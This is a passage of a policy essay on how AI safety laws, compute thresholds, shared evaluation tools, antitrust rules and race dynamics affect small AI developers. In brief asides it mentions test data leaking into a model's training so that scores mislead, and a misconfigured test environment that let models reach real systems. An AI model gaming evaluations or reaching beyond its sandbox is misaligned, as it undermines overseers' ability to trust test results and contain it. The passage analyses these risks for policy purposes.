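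The EU softens the burden through its Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how developers can meet the heavier duties. Its safety chapter says that small and medium-sized companies should have simpler ways to comply, and suggests excusing them from some reporting. The code also calls for outside evaluators, but CSIS notes that a developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. A developer a year behind the leaders might often qualify for the first exception.

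The relief for small companies could reach some well-funded firms. The EU usually counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The laboratory has 150 staff and no sales, so it could qualify despite its $3 billion, provided that no larger company owns 25% or more of it.

### The federal framework and the June order

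In June 2026, a presidential order set up a framework for developers to give the federal government access to their top models before release. CSIS stresses that the framework is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests such models, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Center would probably not be interested in the startup's model.

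The government also has stronger tools. On 12 June it issued an export-control directive barring people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For every $1 billion a year that the models would have earned, those 19 days cost the company about $52 million. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

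This episode does not fit the moat theory well. Anthropic has done more safety work than almost any other developer, yet its strongest models were the ones officials took off the market. No startup suffered anything similar, because none had a model that alarmed the government. But official discretion doesn't necessarily help newcomers. A company with several products can survive 19 days without its best ones, while a newcomer with only one model and no testing agreement might not. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so a newcomer would struggle to find out what officials expect.

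### How compute thresholds age

Cheaper computing brings more firms above a fixed threshold every year. If the price falls by 30 percent a year, the 10^26 operations that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost $34 million in 2026 and $8 million in 2030. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cost less than $1 million in 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates, counted about 18 in May 2026. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

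Better training methods have the opposite effect because they let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after about four and a half years, a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that had taken 10^26 to train. If efficiency tripled every year, this would take about two years. A fixed threshold would then miss new models that are stronger than older ones it still covers.

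Some frontier models already seem to fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 requires reports only on models above the threshold, so Anthropic could legally have released most of the year's Claude models without one. It publishes safety reports anyway, but a less cooperative company with billions in revenue could use the same gap to avoid reporting.

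Estimates of how many models exceed the American threshold differ. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside analysts who counted only a few. CSIS found three in Epoch AI's data for May 2026: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. On that count, SB 53 would bind two companies. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, thinks Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26 operations and Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too, which would make Anthropic the third.

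Epoch AI's count could be too high or too low. Developers rarely publish these figures, so it may miss some models. Epoch AI also identifies models above 10^25 operations by checking whether their benchmark scores match those of models known to be above it. As training becomes more efficient, this method will wrongly include models that used less computing. Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high, and Nesov lowered an estimate of 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models after reading the article. Whether a law binds a company can therefore depend on a number that only the company knows.

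California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Using compute to decide who is covered makes coverage easy for developers to predict but hard for outsiders to verify. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California has to make.

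One alternative is to measure what a model has learned. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A more efficient method lowers the loss without using more computing, so this measure would detect improvements that a compute threshold misses. But it leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning, such as skill at writing code. O'Keefe and Frazier also mention a threshold based on a company's total spending on AI research or computing. That would cover the laboratory, which California's revenue threshold mostly exempts.

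Thresholds can also change what companies do. Brookings reports a worry that developers will stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold, much as banks stayed just below the Dodd-Frank thresholds. CCIA, a technology industry group, objects that small firms can build models as capable and risky as those of large ones. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day need a separate law.

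### The quarrel over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry steers the rules meant to control it towards its own interests. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Anthropic had supported SB 53, which the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group had opposed.

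Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The company also said it would prefer a single federal standard to a set of state laws. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, since a smaller developer above the compute threshold must still file a short report and report incidents. But the three invented firms support his main point, because the startup has no duties in either state and the laboratory could probably meet its duties with one part-time employee.

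Sacks's charge is more plausible as a claim about Anthropic's larger rivals. Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so the law cost it little, and on CSIS's count the companies it bound were OpenAI and xAI. This resembles the strategy of raising rivals' costs, but a few million dollars a year wouldn't slow either company, so Anthropic had little to gain. The threshold also predates SB 53, since President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the same figure.

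Sacks could also argue that the harm comes from the number of laws rather than any one of them. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills, and a startup needs a lawyer to find out which apply to it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A single federal law would reduce these legal costs for everyone, a point on which the administration and Anthropic agree.

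CSIS provides better evidence that industry has shaped the rules. It finds that the bills that became law mostly mirror what companies already do, that more demanding bills failed, and that the same few companies advised lawmakers in both America and Europe. The California and New York bills lost their requirements to hire outside evaluators as the industry opposed them. This influence mainly protects the leading companies from stricter rules and does little to protect them from startups, which most of the stricter versions would also exempt.

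### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, propose protecting small firms with an "automatability trigger", which would delay a law's duties until AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. They expect AI systems to take over much of this work, such as running evaluations, looking for security flaws and filing reports. The trigger would cap the cost of compliance for every firm, unlike a compute threshold, which limits the burden to firms that can probably afford it.

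One example is a law that would ban exporting, without permission, any model that cost more than $10 million in computing and makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Developers now rely heavily on human experts to test for this, which a large firm can manage but a small one might not. The law would take effect a month after the commerce secretary found that an automated test existed, that its false positive and false negative rates were each at most 1 percent, and that every firm could buy it for at most $10,000 per model, which is 0.1 percent of the computing bill for a $10 million model. Firms that used an approved tool properly might also get some legal protection, such as a presumption that they had complied.

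O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. A dangerous ability could arrive before the tool that tests for it, in which case the law would take effect too late. Officials would have difficulty measuring how much money a tool saves. AI can't shorten a compulsory waiting period, guard a building or replace human testers where a rule requires them. If only one or two companies sold approved tools, those sellers could charge high prices, and the firms with the most money would benefit most.

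The error limits may be the hardest part. To show with 95 percent confidence that a test misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, its maker would have to try it on about 300 of them without a miss. That many dangerous models may not exist, and waiting for them to appear would defeat the law's purpose. False alarms are also a problem. If one model in 1,000 were dangerous, a test that was wrong 1 percent of the time would flag about ten safe models for every dangerous one. The developers of those safe models would need human experts to clear them, which the smallest firms would find hardest to afford.

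## Whether shared tests, data and standards can lower the barrier

O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal depends on somebody selling a cheap test that any developer can use. Governments, companies and independent testers already give away a lot of similar material, including test software, crash reports and reporting standards. Sharing lowers the barrier without lowering the standard only if a newcomer gets equally strong evidence for less money. If the cheaper evidence is weaker, the newcomer has met an easier standard, and the public bears the extra risk.

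### What a newcomer can reuse

Safety work is easiest to reuse when it describes hazards or methods of testing. A recording of a child running out from behind a bus is as useful for testing a newcomer's car as Waymo's. Any company that might make the same mistake can learn from an incident report, and test software and reporting formats work for any developer's model. Human benchmarks also transfer, because the crash rate of human drivers in Phoenix is the same whichever robotaxi company uses it for comparison.

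A record of how one system behaves doesn't transfer to another. Waymo's low crash rate comes from its own software and sensors, so it is almost no evidence about a newcomer's car. The UL 4600 standard already lists the topics for a safety case, so a newcomer can copy the outline, but it has to supply its own test results. A carmaker could buy Waymo's whole driving system and rely on much of its record, but it would then be Waymo's customer rather than a competitor.

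Suppose five AI developers each need a test suite that costs $2 million to build and another $100,000 to run on their own model. Working separately, each spends $2.1 million. If they build one suite together and split the bill equally, each pays $400,000 for the suite and $100,000 to run it, which is less than a quarter of the price for the same evidence. A sixth firm that joined on equal terms would pay about $433,000.

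If the five firms kept the suite to themselves, the sixth would still have to spend $2.1 million. It faced the same cost as the others before they cooperated, but now it would pay $1.6 million more than each of them, which is an entry barrier even by Stigler's strict definition. Sharing among incumbents can therefore raise the barrier unless newcomers can join.

Some existing cooperation may have this effect. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members have agreed to share safety information with each other, but few details are public. A startup can read the Forum's published reports, but it doesn't see what the members exchange in private.

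The $1.6 million saving matters most to small developers. It is more than the whole training bill of a startup that spent $1 million on its model, but only 1.6% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Shared tests could bring more small developers into the market without much changing who leads it.

### Four shared tools for AI

In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Each test in Inspect has a set of cases, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a scorer that grades the results. Inspect works with many developers' models and can run an agent's commands inside a container, an isolated space on the computer. A newcomer doesn't have to write this software but still has to check that the container is properly sealed. Groups far smaller than the leading developers can use Inspect too. Drupal, an open-source project for building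 websites, plans to model its own AI tests on Inspect's structure.

Every Eval Ever is a common format and public database for test results. It dates to February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Each record gives the tester, the model, the settings and how the score was calculated, and can include every answer. These details matter because testers can get different scores for the same model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, for which testers reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge test because they used different test software. A newcomer whose model scored 55 could seem better or worse than LLaMA depending on which figure it found.

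By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 tests. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating those tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A newcomer can look up many competitors' scores instead of paying to test those models. But the records have large gaps, and 98 percent of the results don't identify the service that ran the model, even though the choice of service can affect the score. When Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 tests on three models, they got real answers in some cases where the official records contained empty answers with a score of zero.

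STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its checklist covers what result would show that a model is or isn't dangerous, how many questions the test has, who graded the answers, which safeguards were on, how many times the test was run, and how well people do on it. A three-page template helps developers report this information.

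A developer that has never written such a report can use the checklist to learn what outside readers need. STREAM assesses the report rather than the test, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still run a poor test, but readers could then see that the test was poor. STREAM could also add to a small developer's costs, since asking for human results encourages the developer to collect them. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to explain why a human comparison isn't feasible and offer another comparison instead.

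In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent testing. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological dangers, helped write the standard. SecureBio says that in applying it, it asks developers for a version of the model without safety filters, so that it can measure what the model could do if somebody got around the filters. It accepts no funding that depends on the results, and controls its own methods and conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report but can't remove unfavourable findings.

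An unknown startup that agrees to these terms doesn't have to work out what makes an outside test credible. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which studied twelve projects, notes that AEF-1 assumes an outsider is testing a developer's system, and that it fits some of the twelve imperfectly.

| Shared tool | What a newcomer can skip | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Writing software to run and score tests | Run its own model and seal the test environment |
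| Every Eval Ever | Testing many competitors' models for comparison | Test its own model under matching settings |
| STREAM | Working out what a credible report contains | Run good tests and report the results |
| AEF-1 | Negotiating the terms of independent testing from scratch | Find a tester with time, and give it access |

These tools mainly save staff time, which is probably the larger cost. If they let a startup manage with seven safety staff instead of ten, at $500,000 each, it would save $1.5 million a year, many times the $112,000 cost of running a demanding set of tests. But none of the tools would make a thorough safety case for a new model cheap, because most of the evidence has to come from that model.

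### Crash reports, recorded driving and pooled flight data

The law requires driverless car companies to share some safety information. Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required them to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. NHTSA publishes the reports for anyone to download. California also requires reports. Smith and Wansley explain that regulators can demand more from a few fleet owners than from tens of millions of car owners, who are less able to comply with complex rules and more likely to resist them politically.

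A newcomer can learn from these reports where other companies' cars fail before its own cars are on the road. But companies can ask the regulator to withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information, and Tesla has often done so. The reports also leave out near misses, which are much more common than crashes and would probably reveal more hazards.

Shared scenario databases fill part of this gap. The University of Warwick in Britain helped set up Safety Pool, a database where companies and regulators can find test scenarios for automated vehicles. ASAM, a standards body based in Germany, publishes a file format called OpenSCENARIO that lets engineers use the same scenario in different simulators. A newcomer still needs a simulator that accurately represents its own car, and it cannot know whether the companies with the most driving experience have contributed their rarest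 cases.

Several companies have published recordings from their cars' sensors. In 2021, Waymo released more than 100,000 clips of 20 seconds each, about 560 hours in total. At 25 miles an hour, that is about 14,000 miles, which Waymo's fleet now drives in about 35 minutes. Waymo chose clips with interesting behaviour, so they are more useful than the same amount of ordinary driving, but the licence forbids commercial use. The collection therefore helps university researchers, whom a newcomer might later hire, more than it helps the newcomer itself.

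Airlines learned to share much more than this after a crash in December 1974. A TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

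In 1976, NASA began running a confidential system for pilots to report their mistakes. NASA removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Pilots were more willing to report mistakes to NASA because it couldn't take away their licences. Since 2007, airlines have also pooled flight data through a programme run by MITRE, a non-profit research organization. Each airline can compare its own rate of, say, unstable landing approaches with the industry average, but can't see another airline's figures.

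A new airline that joins such a programme gets warnings based on far more flights than it could make itself. Driverless car companies could copy the neutral record-keeper and the protection for people who report mistakes. The benefit might be smaller, because airlines fly the same few types of aircraft while each robotaxi company has its own software. But the cars share roads and many hazards. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, every competitor had a reason to check whether its own cars would do the same. Similarly, any AI developer can learn from Anthropic's report that a misconfigured test environment let its models reach real systems.

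### Keeping some of the tests private

Developers can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a model can answer 40 percent of a test's questions without having seen them, but 30 percent of the questions have leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58 percent. The leak exaggerates the danger if the test measures whether a model knows how to make a weapon, but makes the model look safer than it is if the test measures whether it refuses to help.

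This problem already affects agent tests. Hugging Face's article on evaluation costs cites a study of 17 agent tests, seven of which had no holdout set (questions the tester withholds so developers can't train on them). The Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed one of its agents in December 2025 after finding that test data had leaked into the agent's setup.

SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself and regularly compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the others, since a large gap suggests that the model has seen the others before. It also puts marker text in its tests to find leaked copies, bans developers from training on any of its tests, and gives them only overall scores, which makes it hard to train a model for particular tasks.

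NIST, the American government's standards agency, has begun something similar on a larger scale. NIST (2026) tests models that developers submit voluntarily, using hidden data in a closed environment, and scores them all in the same way. But NIST's *AITE FAQ* lists the first three subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so the programme won't yet help a newcomer show that its model isn't dangerous.

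Using someone else's private test costs a newcomer less than building its own, but the newcomer then depends on whoever controls the test. If the testers evaluate the most capable models first, a startup could wait months for a result that a leading developer gets in days. Pairing the private test with a public practice set would at least let the startup find and fix most problems while it waits.

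### When everyone shares the same mistake

A flawed test does more damage when the whole industry relies on it. In the original version of τ-bench, the customer-service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, according to the Hugging Face article. If every developer had used this test alone as proof of reliability, they would all have been misled in the same way.

Suppose a test suite has a 20 percent chance of missing a particular danger, and separately built suites miss it independently. The table compares three ways five firms could test their models, assuming again that each suite costs $2 million to build.

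| Arrangement | Cost per firm | Chance that a given firm misses the danger | Chance that all five miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own suite | $2 million | 20% | 0.03% |
| All five share one suite | $400,000 | 20% | 20% |
| All five share three separately built suites | $1.2 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |

When firms share one test suite, each is as likely to miss the danger as before, but if one misses it, they all do. When each firm has its own suite, at least one will almost certainly find the danger, but this helps the others only if that firm tells them. Sharing three suites gives every firm much stronger evidence and still costs each of them $800,000 less than working alone.

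Real test designers read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, so three suites would miss more than 0.8 percent. Even so, the example suggests that firms should spend part of what they save on a second and third suite. Accident investigators and independent researchers can also help, because they look for problems that no test covers yet.

### Who writes the standard

Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts that leading firms will want standards that cost their rivals more than themselves. A well-known example involves American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many local governments adopt as law. The steel companies objected that burning plastic could give off toxic fumes, and they recruited 230 people to join the association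 and vote at its meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, the Supreme Court ruled that the campaign was not immune from antitrust law.

Leading firms can also use a standard to go easier on themselves. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) criticizes the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines for counting training computation, the only public ones that Casper and colleagues knew of. The Forum would leave out versions of a model that the developer trained and then discarded. Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations on its final model and 0.5 × 10^26 on discarded versions. If a law used the Forum's method, the developer would fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations. Casper and colleagues would count all 1.3 × 10^26. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that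 a developer wouldn't cross a threshold by doing more safety testing.

A loose standard doesn't keep newcomers out, but it leaves the public with weaker evidence about the largest developers. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could make its standards too strict or too loose. It would be easier to trust if startups, open-weight developers and outside researchers had votes.

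People outside the leading developers also write standards. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the policy institute GovAI helped write STREAM, and outside testers wrote AEF-1. About 150 people commented on the Every Eval Ever format, and anyone can propose a change, though a small group of maintainers settles disputes. These standards are voluntary, so leading developers can ignore any parts they find inconvenient. The industry's own standards will probably spread faster because the largest developers will already be following them.

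### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law limits how far competitors can cooperate, even for safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se" and don't consider the reasons for them. Sharing test software probably falls under the rule of reason, since it limits nobody's output. An agreement to pause development looks much more like a limit on output.

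Felstead applies this to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the developers carries the most risk, and separate contracts with the same auditor fall in between. The commitments and checks that would make a pause work would also be evidence of an agreement.

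AI companies can't count on a court to accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. An American engineers' association banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic, but expects a company's lawyers to worry about years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

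Four chatbot subscribers brought some of these questions to court on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Six days before the suit, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to slow AI development together, and the leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers argue that this amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

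The subscribers will have to persuade the court that public statements of support amounted to an agreement. But the companies have to pay lawyers even if they win, and the suit may discourage others from discussing safety with competitors, especially small developers, which have the least money for lawyers.

Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements, but said the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Altman's view seems right for shared tests, incident reports and reporting standards, but Felstead's analysis supports Amodei's request for a waiver if the companies want to agree on how fast to develop their models.

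Antitrust officials now offer little guidance on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on the subject at the end of the Biden administration, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on replacing the guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked for "safe harbors" for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning rules that describe cooperation the agencies won't challenge. The Mercatus Center wants more certainty for safety testing and standards. The Justice Department's antitrust chief has said that his staff monitor information-sharing between AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

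Several former antitrust officials who answered questions in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* also want clearer guidance, and called for the agencies to restore safe harbours. In *Lawfare*, Felstead recommends new guidance too, and suggests that Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. He opposes a general exemption because he thinks the AI industry is concentrated enough to need close antitrust attention.

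Guidance could also help officials protect newcomers. They could limit a safe harbour to shared test suites that any developer can use on equal terms, which would prevent the five firms in the earlier example from keeping theirs to themselves. But guidance wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits like the subscribers', since the agencies can promise only what they will do. A law would offer more protection. Felstead notes that if Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of danger, obeying the law wouldn't be a conspiracy. Such a law looks unlikely soon, since President Trump has rejected calls for AI regulation.

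### Who could pay for it and run it

Somebody also has to pay for shared tools. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, which everyone needs but no one has enough reason to build alone. Suppose the $2 million test suite is worth $1.5 million to each of the five firms. Together they would gain $7.5 million, but none would build it alone. If all five agree to split the cost equally and the finished suite is free to use, any of them can save $400,000 by dropping out and letting the other four pay. If enough firms drop out, the suite won't get built.

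Charging for access would stop firms from using the suite without paying, but it would also bring back some of the barrier. In the earlier example of a market with room for a fourth seller, a startup could afford fixed costs of up to 4, and needed 3.85 before paying 2.40 for safety tools. If four firms split the cost of the tools, the startup's total would be 3.85 + 0.60 = 4.45, and it would stay out. More than 16 firms would have to share the tools before the startup could afford to enter. If the government paid for the tools, the startup would enter at once.

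Industry bodies, governments and independent testers have different strengths as managers of shared tools.

| Who runs it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Money, expertise and knowledge of real incidents | May favour its members |
| Government | Can make tools free and require reports | Depends on politics and may move slowly |
| Independent tester | Results are more credible to outsiders | Few staff, and limited access to models |

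Industry bodies know the most about what goes wrong, but they decide how much of it to reveal. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside testing as a way to confirm developers' claims and add expertise "where appropriate", which leaves each developer to judge when to involve outsiders.

Governments have already paid for tools that developers of any size can use, including Inspect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives outside testers common guidance from ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, though it covers only automated tests. AISI expects such guidance to make different testers' results easier to compare. Governments can also safely store secret tests on subjects like weapons, which a company or charity might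 not be able to do. But a change of government could end the funding, and developers may be reluctant to report mistakes to officials who can also restrict their models.

Independent testers avoid some of these conflicts but have trouble growing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists only a few, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and says they depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. Donations fund METR, while SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs. Neither arrangement guarantees that a startup can get a test when it needs one.

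Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* takes as its model Germany's TÜV, inspection associations that began by checking steam boilers in the nineteenth century and now test cars, lifts and many other products. A similar system for AI could charge developers according to revenue. A fee of 0.1 percent would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue $20 million a year, enough to build ten $2 million test suites, while a startup with $3 million would pay $3,000. New York already charges large developers for part of the cost of running its AI law, so such a fee is plausible. Developers shouldn't be able to choose their own testers, though, because testers who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient.

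## Whether fewer developers would make AI safer

Shared tools could bring more developers into the market, but the public gains only if a market with many developers is at least as safe as one with few. Some economists and AI researchers doubt that it is. They argue that officials can watch a few firms more closely than many, and that firms competing to be first may skimp on safety. Others answer that independent developers can compensate for each other's failures, and that a dominant firm is hard to control.

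### Policing a few large firms

A government can't fine a firm more than the firm has. Basu and Dixit (2017), in *Too Small to Regulate*, conclude that it is easier to enforce rules on a few large firms than on many small ones. Suppose there are n independent hamburger shops, and each earns h if it obeys a food safety rule and g if it cheats. The government sends m inspectors to different shops at random and takes all the profit of any shop they catch. A cheating shop expects to earn (1 − m/n)g, so it obeys only if

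m/n > (g − h)/g.

If cheating doubles a shop's profit, the government needs 50 inspectors for 100 shops. If one company owns all 100 and loses its whole profit when inspectors catch any shop cheating, the condition becomes m/n > (g − h)/(nh + g − h). The right side equals 1/101, so one inspector is enough.

Basu and Dixit weigh this saving against the higher prices that come with concentration. In their example of an industry with 1,000 outlets, the best number of firms is 16, which supports having fairly large firms but not a monopoly.

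Only part of the example carries over to AI. A company with billions in revenue has more to lose from a fine than a startup. But a catastrophe could cost more than any developer is worth, and bankruptcy would then limit the penalty for large firms too. The inspectors in the example also recognize every violation they see, whereas METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Officials might also prefer a few developers because experts have to review each safety case separately. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each of three frontier companies and the government caps that risk. The group guesses that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent.

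Suppose a thorough review of a frontier model takes ten experts a month, and each developer releases four such models a year. Reviewing three developers' models would take ten full-time experts, and reviewing 20 developers' models would take 67. At $500,000 each, 67 experts would cost about $33.5 million a year, which a large government could easily afford. Finding them would be harder, since outside testers are already short of staff.

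### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how competition could make AI more dangerous. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams.

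Suppose no team knows anybody's ability, including its own, and all choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to it, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

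s = µ/(en),

with a maximum of 1. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win and so bears less of the cost of its own recklessness. If µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

The result also depends on what the teams know. The table shows values from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e = 0.5 for two races, one in which ability matters little (µ = 1) and one in which it matters much more than taking risks (µ = 5).

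| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams raise the chance of disaster in most of these races, but lower it when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a larger field. AI developers probably fall between the last two rows, since they publish benchmark scores but keep some of their strongest models to themselves.

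All this assumes that one team wins everything and the race then ends, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that safety always slows a team down. It also assumes that no customer pays more for a safer product and no regulator requires one. An article in Lawfare disputes that AI competition is a race, arguing that it has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy what the leaders learn, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover dominant. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) argues that being first matters more than that, because leaders gain data from users, customers face switching costs, and a leader's best model helps build the next one.

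More recent models also find that extra competitors add risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda as favouring policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may ask for regulation because a common rule relieves the pressure to keep up with rivals. This explanation is more generous than saying that companies want regulation to raise rivals' costs, but both could be true of the same company.

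Gan models labs that choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, from the point at which AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Gan took the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition so that the three-lab result would match it, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. A common limit on research speed would cut the risk to 6 percent with all three labs still competing. If only one lab slowed to that speed, the risk would be 57 percent.

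### What independent developers add

Smith and Wansley argue that competition can make robotaxis safer. Engineers design airliners so that a backup takes over when one system fails, which works only if the same fault doesn't disable both. Driving systems from two independent companies could back each other up in one car. Suppose each fails dangerously once in a million miles. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail together once in a trillion miles. If 1 percent of failures had a shared cause, they would fail together about once in 100 million miles, still 100 times less often than one system alone.

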